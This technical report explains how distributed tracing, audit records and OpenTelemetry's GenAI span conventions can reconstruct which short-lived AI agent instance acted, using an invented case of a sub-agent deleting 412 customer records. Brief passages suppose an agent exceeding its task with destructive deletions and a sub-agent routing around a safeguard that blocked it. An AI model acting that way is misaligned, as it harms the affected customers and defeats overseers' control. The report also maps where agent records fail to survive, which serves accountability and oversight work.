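# Distributed tracing and audit logs for reconstructing which AI agent instance acted

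## What has to be established after an agent instance is gone

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. At each step, the model processes its instructions and everything that has happened so far, then outputs a request for an action such as a web search or a database query. The program adds the result to the model's input and repeats the loop until the task is finished or something stops it. Agents delete files, send messages and make payments, and when one of those actions does damage, somebody has to find out how it happened. An employee or an ordinary server is still there when that inquiry starts, but an agent often runs as many short-lived copies that share one configuration and one login, and every copy may be gone before anyone notices the damage. Attribution then means working out from records alone which copy acted. The number of copies can be large. According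 to Infosecurity Magazine, roughly 700 OpenAI agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Instances, orchestrators and sub-agents

An agent instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own context, start and end. The context is the text the model works from: its instructions, the task, and the results of earlier actions. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an instance in almost the same way, by its context window and initial user. Two chat sessions with the same chatbot are therefore two instances, and regenerating a reply creates another. The paper treats instances as causally independent unless they interact or affect something they share, such as one user's bank account.

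The harness is the ordinary software around the model that assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and records what happened. Many of those calls go to a tool server, a separate program that carries out the requested action. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used protocol for such calls.

An orchestrator is an agent instance that starts other instances, called sub-agents, and gives them work. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a typical arrangement in which a lead agent plans the research, starts three to five sub-agents in parallel, each with its own context window, and combines their results. Early versions sometimes started 50 sub-agents for a simple query. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, sub-agents can also start sub-agents. Anthropic's documentation gives default limits of three layers below the main conversation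 and 20 sub-agents running at once, with no limit on the total over a session.

Each new invocation there creates a new instance, but a finished sub-agent can also resume, with its full history, as a new run under its old identifier. One identifier can therefore cover two separate stretches of work. Two instances can also share most of their history, because a "fork" starts with a copy of its parent's entire conversation.

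### An invented example

In this invented case, an employee asks an orchestrator on 3 March to clean up duplicate entries in the company's customer database. The orchestrator starts three sub-agents, A, B and C, from one configuration, with the same model, instructions and tools. A looks for matching email addresses, B for matching postal addresses and C for matching phone numbers, each across the whole customer table. All three reach the database through one tool server and with one shared credential, a key or account whose use does not show which of them acted. Between 14:06 and 14:09, while all three are running, one of them deletes 412 customer records that were not duplicates. Each sub-agent ran in its own container, an isolated environment holding a program and its files, and by 14:30 the platform has removed every container, including the orchestrator's. Someone notices the missing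 customers on 12 March, nine days after the deletion, and the investigation starts.

The database log has survived. It contains 412 lines of this form:

```
03-03 14:07:22  account=crm_agents  from=10.0.4.17  DELETE FROM customers WHERE id=88213
```

The account is the shared credential, so it does not distinguish the three sub-agents. The network address does not either, because it belongs to the tool server, which opened the connection on behalf of all three. Even without a shared server, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns, an IP address may not reliably identify an agent instance. Cockroach Labs, which has a commercial interest in the point because it sells a database, says that logs for a shared service account show what the account accessed but not which agent acted. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) report in *AI Identity* that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API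 keys and that only 21.9% treat agents as independent holders of an identity.

A longer log of the same kind would not help. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves the simple result that if checking a rule requires a certain field, and no relevant log entry contains that field, nobody can tell from the log whether the system followed the rule, however many events the log holds. The paper states this for compliance rules such as "this tool needs prior approval", but the same reasoning applies to attribution. None of the 412 lines contains an instance identifier, so 4,000 more lines without one would leave the investigator with the same three candidates.

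The investigator also can't rely on running the job again, because agents behave differently from run to run even with identical prompts, as Anthropic found when debugging its research system. If C deletes records in the repeat, that is weak evidence about what C did on 3 March.

### Why so little remains

A model's weights do not change while an agent works, so they hold no record of the run. Whatever guided the instance was in its context, and that text is lost once the run ends unless the harness or another system that handled it has stored a copy. The orchestrator also has little record of what a sub-agent did. In Anthropic's agent development kit, only a sub-agent's final message returns to its parent, while the intermediate tool calls and results stay inside the sub-agent. If the sub-agent that deleted the records finished with "duplicates removed", the orchestrator received only those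 two words.

The container is lost next, often by design. Anthropic documents a hosting pattern called "ephemeral sessions", which creates a container for each task and destroys it when the task completes. A running container writes its files to a temporary layer that, according to Docker's *Storage drivers*, does not persist after the container is deleted. Docker states that volumes, which are storage outside the container, keep their data after the containers that used them are removed. However, someone must set up the volume beforehand. According to Anthropic's hosting guide, an agent's memory files and working files need a mounted volume or a copy in outside storage to persist.

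A retention setting doesn't protect files that are deleted along with their container. Claude Code writes a separate transcript file for each sub-agent and, by default, deletes it after 30 days. The nine days in the example are well within that period, but the files are in the home directory, which is part of the container's temporary layer if no volume is mounted there. The transcripts would therefore have disappeared on the afternoon of 3 March, long before the 30 days were up.

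Nine days is also a short delay by recent standards. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June, and that the agency, Services Australia, heard of it only on 10 September, twelve weeks later.

### Four questions that come apart

An investigator who asks "who did it?" is asking several things at once:

1. Which instance acted: A, B or C?
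2. What started that instance? It could be the orchestrator, another sub-agent, a scheduled job, or a person who resumed an old session.
3. Under whose authority did it act? Some person or organisation approved a task, and the approval either covered deletion or did not.
4. Is the record intact, or could someone have changed or removed entries between 3 March and 12 March?

Suppose the tool server recorded the calling instance for every request, and the recorded instance is "B" for all 412 deletions. If the records are accurate, the investigator knows which instance acted, though an identifier in a log does not prove who sent the request. The records do not show whether the orchestrator or another sub-agent started B, or whether the employee who asked for a clean-up wanted duplicates deleted or merged. The credential allowed deletion, which establishes only that the database would accept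 the requests.

Authority is the easiest of the four to lose as work passes between agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes workflows in which every hop carries a valid identity, yet no record connects the last action to the task a human approved. One cause is that intermediate agents may summarise the task, or drop it, before passing work on. Nian and colleagues give a case in which agent A delegates to agent B, B uses a third party's add-on, and the add-on calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log contains B's call but nothing about A, so an investigator can identify the immediate executor but can't trace the delegation behind it.

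An investigator can also establish what started the culprit, or that the log is intact, without identifying the culprit. A list of every start would show that the orchestrator launched A, B and C at 14:02, but not which of them acted. The database team might protect its log so well that no one could alter a line undetected, but the investigator still couldn't tell the instances apart if all 412 entries recorded the same shared account.

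Nian and colleagues divide the requirements slightly differently, into five conditions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They too hold that each can fail while the others are met. In their example of missing context, an agent queries customer records and then sends an email. The log records both actions but omits that a policy check blocked the first version of the email, that the agent rewrote it, and that a human approved the second attempt. Without those steps, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary execution from an attempt to get around the rule. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) goes further and treats the sequence of actions, rather than any single action, as the unit of harm. If a safeguard had blocked the sub-agent's first deletion and the sub-agent had found another route, the 412 lines in the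 database log could look exactly as they do now.

Naming the model or the deployment answers none of the four questions. Otsuka and colleagues separate levels of identity that are often confused: the trained model, the configured agent, the workload (one particular execution on one particular machine) and the authority delegated to it. A, B and C share a model and a configuration but are different workloads, and one configuration may run as thousands of workloads at once. "The clean-up agent did it" therefore fits all three sub-agents, and would also fit a fourth started by an intruder.

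### Where evidence may survive, and who holds it

Outside the vanished containers, five places may still hold something about the deletions.

| Place | What it may hold | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Transcripts, tool calls with their arguments, which instance started which | The company running the agents |
| Model provider | The model's inputs and replies, for as long as the provider keeps them | The provider |
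| Tool server | Each incoming call and the query that resulted | The same company or an outside vendor |
| Operating system | Processes, file access and network connections on the host machine | The host's owner: the company, a cloud provider or a sandbox vendor |
| Affected service | The 412 deletions, with time and account | The service's operator, here the company's own database team |

The harness is potentially the richest source, since it handles both the model's requests and the results. However, the party whose conduct may be in dispute controls the harness, and if it ran inside the container and exported nothing, its records are gone. Containers on one machine normally share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a recorder on the host can outlive every container, but only if someone had switched it on before 3 March.

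Control can also depend on a technical choice made without an investigation in mind. On Microsoft's platform for hosted agents, the platform keeps the message history if a developer uses stored conversations under one protocol. Under another protocol, the platform stores no conversation history, and the customer's container has to manage it. Where a vendor supplies the sandbox, the customer may not carry out the clean-up. In OpenAI's hosted version, deleting a session sends a request to remove the sandbox.

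*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* proposes that developers build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, outcomes and reasoning, that deployers configure it and protect the logs, and that whoever operates the orchestration layer keep the trail coherent across agents and organisations. It is sensible to give that last duty to the orchestration operator, but guidance does not give the operator access to an outside vendor's logs.

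### Four ways to keep a usable record

Much of the data companies already collect about agents is telemetry, meaning the traces, metrics and logs that engineers use to operate and debug a system. Telemetry may be incomplete by design, because engineers can investigate slow responses using a fraction of the traffic. An audit record is kept as evidence of one action, and every action of that kind is meant to have one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows what a record might contain when one agent asks another to delete a file: the verified identity of the caller, the identity of the agent that did the work, the task, the authorisation, the time and the outcome. The gap between telemetry and audit records is older than agents, as *Agent Flight Recorder* points out, and tamper-evident logs already existed to close it for human operators and cloud services.

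Investigators can draw on four kinds of records, which a company can combine. Distributed tracing passes identifiers along with each request, so that engineers can later join timed records from many programs into one tree of calls. Separate audit records store one entry per consequential action, apart from the telemetry. Recording from the operating system captures processes, files and network connections without relying on the harness to report them. Lineage records log every start, including which instance started which, when, from what configuration and with what credential. Lineage records borrow from research on data provenance. PROV-AGENT, one of several such projects that *Operational Identity* (2026) lists, extends W3C PROV, a web standard for describing where data came from, to cover prompts, responses, decisions and interactions between agents.

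The approaches differ on five points. The first is authenticity: whether the letter "B" in a record shows that B made the call, or only that some program wrote "B". The second is completeness, which matters most to the case for audit records because a system that keeps one trace in a hundred may well have kept none of the clean-up job. The third is continuity between vendors, since an identifier that the harness sends may never reach the log of a tool server that another company runs. The fourth is tampering, which includes someone with access leaving an entry out without altering any others. The fifth is retention, where there are reasons both to keep and to delete the transcripts, because those that would explain the deletions are likely to contain the customers' personal data.

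## The case for distributed tracing: rebuilding a call tree from trace and span identifiers

Engineers met the problem of the shared database account long before there were AI agents. Many services at Google keep their data in Bigtable, a storage system that stores its own files in another system, GFS. Heavy GFS traffic from one part of Bigtable may come mostly from one user or from several, and the two cases look the same from GFS. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes Google's remedy. Each request carries an identifier from program to program, and every program attaches it to its own records, so the owner of a shared service can see which users cause the load. The customer database in the invented example has the same problem as GFS, because its log shows only the tool server's connection, not where the request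 came from.

### From X-Trace to Dapper

*X-Trace* (Fonseca, Porter and colleagues, 2007) uses Wikipedia as an example. In June 2006, its servers included 33 web caches, 105 web servers and 14 database servers. If a user edits a page, reloads it and still gets the old version, one of the caches is probably returning a stale copy, but the administrators have no common way to match entries across so many logs. Repeating the request may not help, since it would most likely take a different path.

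X-Trace puts a task identifier into the first request, and each program copies it into every resulting request. Each operation also has its own identifier and records the identifier of the operation that caused it. The programs send reports of these operations to separate storage, where an engineer can later join the reports into a tree. Fonseca and colleagues tried this on a photo-sharing site with about 200 visitors a day. When they planted a fault in a script on the web server, the trace contained no reports from the database, so the failure had to lie in the script. In a separate benchmark, tracing cut a web server's throughput by 15%.

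Dapper resembles X-Trace in design but ran at a far larger scale. One web search at Google could involve thousands of machines and many services, each built by a different team, and an engineer who knew that a search was slow often couldn't guess which service was at fault. Dapper's builders put the tracing code into a few libraries that nearly all of Google's programs already used, so most application programmers didn't have to change anything. The code was under 1,000 lines in C++ and under 800 in Java, and a single trace could include programs in both languages. Sigelman and colleagues estimate that nearly every production process supported tracing. Only 73 applications, out of thousands, needed manual work to pass the identifiers on.

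Many companies already trace their ordinary services, and if the tool server is among them, only the harness has to be added. The programs can be written in different languages, because tracing only requires them to pass short pieces of text to each other. Tracing also records causes. A deletion timestamped 14:07:22 could have come from A, B or C, but its parent identifier records which operation issued it. Some older systems tried to infer such connections statistically from the timing of messages, which takes more data to become accurate. That method would have little data for telling apart three sub-agents that sent similar queries through one server in the same minutes.

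Google was an unusually easy place to do this, however, because nearly all of its programs communicated through one framework. Sigelman and colleagues themselves credit the "somewhat unusual homogeneity" of its systems. A company whose agents call tools from several vendors has no such framework. *Network-Centric Distributed Tracing with DeepFlow* (2023) argues more generally that fast-changing services make tracing frameworks a significant burden to use and maintain, and that complex infrastructure creates blind spots on the network side. The technique can fairly be called "already deployed", but that does not show that any particular company's agents and tools share a trace.

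### The traceparent value

Tracing vendors at first used their own formats for the identifiers, so a request could lose them when it passed from one vendor's system to another's. Google's *W3C Trace Context Specification* (2019) attributes the push for a common format to components that developers don't control, such as managed services and load balancers. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, took over the work. According to W3C (2019), many platforms and software kits were implementing the format before it became final.

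W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) defines two HTTP headers, which are named lines of information sent along with a web request. The main one is `traceparent`. If sub-agent B called the tool server to delete customer 88213, its harness might send this (invented) value:

```
traceparent: 00-5f2d9c41e8a07b36c19e04d7a2b8f365-6c52e1f0937ab84d-01
```

| Field | Value here | Length | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
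| Version | `00` | 1 byte | Version of the format |
| Trace identifier | `5f2d…f365` | 16 bytes | The same for every span in the trace |
| Parent identifier | `6c52…b84d` | 8 bytes | The caller's current span, which becomes the parent of the receiver's span |
| Flags | `01` | 1 byte | Eight switches, of which version 00 uses one: the caller may have recorded this trace |

Each byte takes two characters, so the trace identifier is 32 characters long and the parent identifier 16. Neither may be all zeros. W3C prefers random trace identifiers and forbids personal information in the header, so the value contains no information about the agent, the model or the employee. An investigator who finds `6c52e1f0937ab84d` in a log can use it only by looking up the matching span, which is impossible if nobody kept that span.

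The companion header, `tracestate`, lets each tracing system add its own data. W3C illustrates it with two fictional vendors, Congo and Rojo. Congo's client sends `congo=t61rcWkgMzE`. Rojo's server adds its own entry on the left, producing `rojo=00f067aa0ba902b7,congo=t61rcWkgMzE`. The leftmost entry shows which system wrote the current `traceparent`. When the request re-enters Congo's system, Congo replaces its earlier entry, since each system may have only one. The header therefore records each system's latest position and can't serve as a history of the route.

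A third header, `baggage`, can carry a readable label such as "sub-agent B", which the other two are not meant for. It holds key-value pairs that the application chooses. W3C's *Propagation format for distributed context* (2024) gives the example `userId=alice`, which lets later programs add the user's name to their logs. The harness could send `instance=B` in the same way, and the tool server could write it into its log even if it recorded no spans. However, every program in between would have to pass the header on, which the specification recommends but does not require. A platform may also drop entries once the list exceeds 64 entries or 8,192 bytes. W3C warns that baggage can reach other systems, so a company should remove anything private before a request leaves its control.

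### Passing the context from caller to receiver

In the example, the context passes from B's harness to the tool server as follows:

1. B's model outputs a request to delete customer 88213. The harness opens a span for the call, gives it the new identifier `6c52…`, and records the span of B's whole run as its parent.
2. The harness *injects* the context. It writes the trace identifier and `6c52…` into the `traceparent` header and sends the request.
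3. The tool server *extracts* the context. It reads the header and checks that the fields are valid.
4. The tool server opens a child span with the same trace identifier, a new identifier of its own, `7f13…`, and `6c52…` as the parent.
5. For any further request, the tool server opens another span and puts that span's identifier into the outgoing header.

The harness and the tool server each send their spans to a collector, a separate program that stores them. The two programs don't need to contact each other again, and only the identifiers travel with the request. Uptrace's *OpenTelemetry Trace Context Propagation [Python]* shows a receiver that extracts the header and opens the child span in about ten lines of code.

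The orchestrator must also pass on its context when it starts A, B and C. If each sub-agent is a separate program in its own container, there may be no web request to carry a header. *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers*, from the open-source tracing project OpenTelemetry, describes how a parent program can instead put the context in environment variables, the named settings that a program receives when it starts. Other users or processes with sufficient permissions may be able to read these variables, so they are unsuitable for secrets.

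A missing trace context causes no error message. When a request has no `traceparent`, W3C's procedure is to create a new trace identifier, and Dapr's *W3C trace context overview* describes the same behaviour in Dapr, a software layer that handles communication between services. If the orchestrator passed no context to its sub-agents, each would start its own trace, and the investigator would find four valid but unconnected traces. Google Cloud's *Trace context* says that applications without a suitable library must pass the context to child operations themselves, and a home-made harness may well lack such a library.

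### Rebuilding the tree for the deleted customers

Suppose now that the harness and the tool server passed the context correctly, and that their spans went to a collector outside the containers. On 12 March, the investigator searches for the trace that contains the deletion of customer 88213. Eight of its spans appear below in the order they ended, with only the first four characters of each identifier.

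| Span | Parent | Recorded by | Operation | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `80ea` | `7f13` | Tool server | DELETE query, customer 88213 | 14:07:22 | 14:07:22 |
| `7f13` | `6c52` | Tool server | Handle `delete_customer` | 14:07:22 | 14:07:22 |
| `6c52` | `3e91` | Harness | Call `delete_customer` | 14:07:21 | 14:07:23 |
| `5a6f` | `4d08` | Harness | Call `find_matches` | 14:07:20 | 14:07:24 |
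| `3e91` | `1a7c` | Harness | Run of sub-agent B | 14:02:05 | 14:10:47 |
| `2b40` | `1a7c` | Harness | Run of sub-agent A | 14:02:05 | 14:11:02 |
| `4d08` | `1a7c` | Harness | Run of sub-agent C | 14:02:06 | 14:12:11 |
| `1a7c` | none | Harness | Run of the orchestrator | 14:01:48 | 14:12:30 |

The investigator starts with the query, `80ea`, and looks up its parent, `7f13`, the tool server's handling of the call. The parent of that span is `6c52`, the harness's call to the tool. Its parent is `3e91`, B's run, and the parent of B's run is `1a7c`, the orchestrator's. The search ends there because `1a7c` has no parent, which makes it the root of the trace. Repeating this for the other rows gives the whole tree:

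```
1a7c  orchestrator
├── 2b40  sub-agent A
├── 3e91  sub-agent B
│   └── 6c52  call delete_customer
│       └── 7f13  tool server handles the call
│           └── 80ea  DELETE query, customer 88213
└── 4d08  sub-agent C
    └── 5a6f  call find_matches
```

C's search overlapped with the deletion, so C would look as suspicious as B from the timestamps alone. The parent identifiers place the search under C and the deletion under B. These identifiers stay correct when two machines' clocks disagree, which can easily make a child appear to start a second before its parent. Dapper's analysis tools use the tree to bound these clock errors, since a server can't receive a request before the client sends it.

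The trace still has to connect to the database log, which contains no span identifiers. The investigator can match the two by customer number if the tool server stored that number with the span. It may not have done so. Dapper recorded the names of remote calls and left out their contents for privacy, and a span named `delete_customer` with no number attached could belong to any of the 412 deletions. Fonseca and colleagues found a more direct connection for their photo site. They put the identifiers into a comment inside each database query, which the database ignores when it runs the query but can still report. With the same technique, the log entry for customer 88213 would contain this statement:

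```
DELETE FROM customers WHERE id=88213 /* 00-5f2d9c41e8a07b36c19e04d7a2b8f365-80ea57c3f1649b2d-01 */
```

Each of the 412 lines would then lead to its own span, and the shared account would no longer matter much.

The tree leads to B because the harness's developers chose to record B's entire run as one labelled span, using attribute names that OpenTelemetry has begun to standardise for agents. A span describes an operation, and the trace format does not require one per agent instance. A harness that recorded only individual tool calls, all directly under the orchestrator, would produce an equally valid tree without the three sub-agents.

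### Where a call tree fits agents badly

A call tree suits a program that asks another for something and waits for the answer, but agents often work differently. An orchestrator may start its sub-agents in the background and finish while they are still working. The trace format can still record this, because under OpenTelemetry's *Tracing API*, ending a span has no effect on its children, and an ended span can still become a parent. B's deletion at 14:07 would remain under an orchestrator that finished at 14:03.

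The call tree will have a gap if a parent's span never reaches the collector. If the platform destroyed B's container before the harness could send the span for B's run, 412 deletions would have the parent `3e91`, but no stored span would have that identifier. The investigator would still know that a single operation issued all the deletions. Other calls with the same parent might help identify that operation. For example, a series of searches for matching postal addresses would point to B. Fonseca and colleagues list lost reports among the limitations of X-Trace and warn that an engineer may mistake missing data for a failure in the system itself.

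Retries can inflate the call count. If the reply to a deletion is lost and the harness sends the call again, the tree contains two sibling calls with different identifiers, and the investigator finds 413 calls for 412 missing customer records. Neither identifier marks the second call as a repeat. Similarly, one level up, if a sub-agent crashes and the orchestrator starts a replacement with the same task, the tree shows which of the two runs deleted a record but not that one replaced the other.

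An orchestrator may leave tasks in a queue for sub-agents to pick up later. OpenTelemetry has separate kinds of span for the program that schedules such work and the program that carries it out. The trace still links the two if the trace context is stored in the queued message, just as X-Trace's identifiers stay with an email that a server holds for later forwarding.

Batching distorts the call tree more. Suppose the tool server collects deletion requests from B and C and sends them to the database as one query. OpenTelemetry allows a span at most one parent, so the query appears under B or under C. Sigelman and colleagues report this limitation in Dapper, where grouping several traced requests into one operation makes only one of them appear responsible for what can be a deceptively large amount of work. If C had asked for three deletions and B for 409, the tree could assign all 412 to C.

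Some actions also have several causes without any batching. For example, A might find customers who share an email address while C finds customers who share a phone number. The orchestrator then combines the two lists and tells B to delete everyone on both. The tree correctly shows the orchestrator as the parent of B's run, but it doesn't connect the deletion with either list. X-Trace has the same gap because it can't naturally represent requests that merge into one.

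### Span links

OpenTelemetry handles this with span links, which are references from one span to another that do not make either the parent. A link contains the other span's trace context and, optionally, attributes. A span can have any number of links, to spans in the same trace or in different ones. Datadog's *Span Links* recommends them for operations that are causally related but lack the usual parent-child relation. For a batch, the documentation of OpenTelemetry's Perl library on MetaCPAN suggests one span for the whole operation, linked to a span for each item. The tool server's query would then have links to B's 409 requests and C's three. A repeated call could link to the first attempt, and B's run could link to the searches by A and C.

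Links don't have a standard meaning, however. In OpenCensus, an older tracing project, each link had a type: child, parent or unknown. An OpenTelemetry link has only optional attributes to describe the relationship. A harness can use these to mark one link as "retry" and another as "input", but an investigator who works with two vendors' traces may find different labels or none. The choice between parent and link can also depend on a setting. Datadog's *Trace Context Propagation* explains that if a request arrives with trace contexts in several formats, they are checked in an order the operator configures. The first valid one continues the trace and the others become links. Two services with different settings could therefore place the same request under different parents.

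A program can record a link only if it has information about the connection. Suppose A writes its list of supposed duplicates to a shared file, and B reads the file a minute later. No request passes between them, so there is no header to carry A's trace context to B. The harness can link B's run to A's only if someone designed it to store that trace context next to the file. Once B has read the list, its context contains the list along with the orchestrator's instructions and the results of earlier searches. The harness could link the deletion to the source of each of these texts, but the links would not show which text led the model to delete. If A had put 412 customers on the list by mistake, the parent identifiers would lead the investigator to B, but the investigator would need the contents of the file to find A's error.

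## What OpenTelemetry's conventions record about an agent

The trace format fixes how one span refers to another, but developers choose how a span describes the work. One vendor's harness might label B's run `agent=crm-cleanup` and another's `assistant_name=crm-cleanup`. An investigator with records from both would have to learn each vendor's labels, because a search for the wrong label returns nothing. A semantic convention is an agreement on such labels. OpenTelemetry's conventions specify the names of spans and of their attributes (the named values attached to a span), as well as each attribute's type, meaning and valid values. If both vendors follow the conventions, an investigator can find both sets of records with one search.

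The older conventions cover things like web requests and database queries. Greptime (2026), which makes a telemetry database, points out that an attribute such as `http.request.method` is meaningless for a call to a language model. OpenTelemetry therefore formed a group for generative AI in April 2024. The group first covered single model calls and later added agents, tool calls, recorded content and quality evaluation. Its attribute names begin with `gen_ai`.

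### The spans of an agent's run

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating and running agents, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for tool calls.

| Operation | What the span covers | Who emits it | Required | Included when available | Only by choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `create_agent` | Creating an agent, usually on a remote service | The caller | Operation, provider | Agent's identifier, name and version; model | Instructions |
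| `invoke_agent`, client form | A call to an agent on a remote service | The caller | Operation, provider | The same, plus conversation identifier and token counts | Instructions, messages, tool definitions |
| `invoke_agent`, internal form | A run of an agent in the caller's own process | The harness | Operation, provider | As in the client form, without the server's address | As in the client form |
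| `invoke_workflow` | A process made up of several agents or other AI operations | The harness | Operation | Workflow name | Messages |
| `execute_tool` | One tool call | The harness, or the company's own code | Operation | Tool name, type and call identifier | Arguments, result |

Creating an agent is different from starting an instance. If the company had set up its clean-up agent on a remote service in January, it would have one `create_agent` span from January and three `invoke_agent` spans from 3 March.

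The client form of `invoke_agent` suits services such as Amazon's Bedrock Agents, and the internal form suits frameworks such as LangChain and CrewAI, which run agents inside the calling program. The conventions define no span for the remote service's side of the call. If the service emits nothing, the caller's span can show that agent B ran from 14:02 to 14:10 and how much text its model processed, but not what B did. Runs can also be counted twice. If the orchestrator's harness emits a client span for each sub-agent and the harness in each container emits an internal one, each run produces two spans, so three runs would be counted as six.

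Two frameworks can record the same arrangement of agents with different spans. OpenTelemetry's conventions reserve `invoke_workflow` for frameworks that can reliably distinguish a workflow from an agent. CrewAI has a separate concept for a group of agents, so it should emit the workflow span. Google's ADK uses agents to direct other agents and emits `invoke_agent` for both. An investigator who searches for workflow spans would therefore miss every orchestrator built with ADK. The workflow span has a name but no identifier of its own, so two clean-up jobs on the same day would differ only in their trace and span identifiers.

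The tool span is the closest of the five to the deletion. Its attribute list, in the text from about version 1.40, doesn't include an agent or conversation identifier, so the span can't be connected to B if its parent span is lost. The tool span may also be missing, because companies often run tools from their own code, which automatic instrumentation may not reach. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans by hand in such cases.

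OpenTelemetry warns that the required attribute `gen_ai.provider.name` may not identify the actual provider. Many companies offer models through an interface that copies OpenAI's, and the software producing the span may not detect the difference, so OpenTelemetry asks only for the software's "best knowledge" of the provider. An investigator who relied on the attribute could ask the wrong company for its logs. The model name and server address, where present, can help check it.

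### Which attributes single out sub-agent B

Suppose the harness followed the conventions on 3 March. B's run might have produced this (invented) span, shortened here:

```
name                      invoke_agent crm-cleanup
span identifier           3e91…
parent identifier         1a7c…
gen_ai.operation.name     invoke_agent
gen_ai.provider.name      example_provider
gen_ai.agent.id           agent_52Kd
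gen_ai.agent.name         crm-cleanup
gen_ai.agent.version      2.3.0
gen_ai.conversation.id    conv_8b1f
```

A and C came from the same configuration, so their spans could easily have the same agent identifier, name and version. The table shows what each candidate attribute can establish.

| Attribute | What it identifies | Does it single out B? |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.agent.id` | An agent | Only if the harness creates a new value at each start |
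| `gen_ai.agent.name` | An agent, by a readable name | Only if the harness gives each sub-agent its own name |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | A conversation, session or thread | Only if each sub-agent has a separate conversation and never resumes it |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | One tool call | Not alone, but it can lead to B's transcript |
| `service.instance.id` | One running copy of a program | Only if B had a program to itself |

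OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* defines `gen_ai.agent.id` as "the unique identifier of the GenAI agent", which leaves open whether "agent" means a stored configuration or one run of it. The example value begins with `asst_`, the prefix OpenAI uses for stored assistants. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* takes the identifier, name and version to show which software ran. Many harnesses will probably use them that way, but a harness that generated a new identifier each time an agent started would also fit the definition. An investigator can check by comparing spans that overlap in time. If concurrent runs A, B and C all have `agent_52Kd`, the value belongs to the configuration.

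The conversation identifier is more promising, since each sub-agent has its own context. However, a harness might treat the employee's whole session as one conversation, in which case the orchestrator and all three sub-agents would share an identifier. A resumed sub-agent would probably keep its old identifier. The attribute may also be missing. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, developers should record it when the identifier is readily available, for example because a framework manages the conversation history, but it is optional for developers who manage the history themselves.

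An investigator can also use a tool call identifier to trace an action to B, though less directly. In OpenTelemetry's example of a recorded conversation, the model's tool call contains an identifier beginning with `call_`, and the tool's result contains the same identifier. The tool's span can contain it too. If the span for a deletion has `call_9fT2`, the investigator can search the surviving transcripts for that value and find the conversation containing the tool call. This works even when the parent span is lost, but it requires a transcript from the harness or the model provider.

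The attribute `service.instance.id` comes from OpenTelemetry's general conventions and describes the program that emits the spans. In the example, each sub-agent ran in its own container, so the three copies of the harness would have different values. If one copy of the harness had run all three sub-agents, they would have shared one value. A long-running harness would also use the same value for B and for an unrelated agent an hour later. OpenTelemetry's changelog lists a draft proposal for updating descriptions of things that exist for less time than the program, which would include an agent instance inside a long-running harness. How to treat spans already in progress was still an open question.

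The span identifier `3e91` remains unique whatever the attributes contain, but it may not connect B's run to anything outside the trace, because a transcript file or container log probably won't contain it unless the harness wrote it there. A company can add its own attribute, such as `crm.instance=B`, and write the same value into its other logs. This takes little work and would let the company match B's records across those logs, although another vendor's software would not search for the attribute.

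None of these attributes records who authorised the agent to act or under what limits. As TinyFish argues, they help a developer find the faulty build, but not an auditor who needs to establish the agent's authority.

### What Drupal's AI module emits

The AI module for Drupal, a widely used system for running websites, departs from the common names. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, an entry in the project's issue tracker, describes a tag for the agent's thread that has the same value for a parent's calls and its sub-agents' calls. If the clean-up job had run there, the tag would have had the same value for the orchestrator, A, B and C, so it could not have been used to distinguish them. The spans also have two attributes of Drupal's own, `provider_request_id` and `provider_request_parent_id`, which identify a request and its parent.

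Every dashboard or debugging tool needs its own code to interpret these labels and rebuild the groups. Drupal's developers had already introduced one new prefix that no existing tool could read. They propose using `gen_ai.conversation.id` instead, which would make the group easier for outside software to find. But if that attribute holds the thread's value, the orchestrator and its sub-agents will still share it, and an investigator will need the parent identifiers to tell them apart.

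The release notes for *@ai-sdk/otel@1.0.0*, a telemetry package in Vercel's toolkit for building AI applications, list support for the generative AI conventions as a new feature. Vercel's supplemental attributes are opt-in, so an investigator can't assume the record contains any of them.

### Prompts, replies and arguments

By default, an agent's spans contain almost none of the text that explains its behaviour. OpenTelemetry tells developers of instrumentation, the code that produces the spans, not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in, because this text is often large and sensitive. The arguments and results of tool calls are opt-in too. For one of B's deletions, the difference would look like this:

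| Attribute | Default record | With arguments and results switched on |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | `execute_tool` | `execute_tool` |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | `delete_customer` | `delete_customer` |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | `call_9fT2` | `call_9fT2` |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | absent | `{"id": 88213}` |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | absent | `{"deleted": 1}` |

The default record has the same gap as Dapper's, since none of the 412 tool spans contains a customer number. If the parent identifiers are intact, the record may still establish that B made the calls, but it leaves out most of what would explain them. B's instructions would show whether it had permission to delete. The messages sent to its model would show whether the orchestrator told it to delete or merge the duplicates, and whether A supplied a faulty list. The definitions of B's tools, also opt-in, would show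 whether `delete_customer` came with a warning.

The default record includes many technical details. An `invoke_agent` span normally contains the temperature, which controls how much a model's replies vary, and the number of tokens, the units of text that models process. It also contains the random seed if the request had one. These details would help someone repeat the run if the record also included the input text. Without that text, the investigator might learn that B's model processed 41,000 tokens but could not read what it was given.

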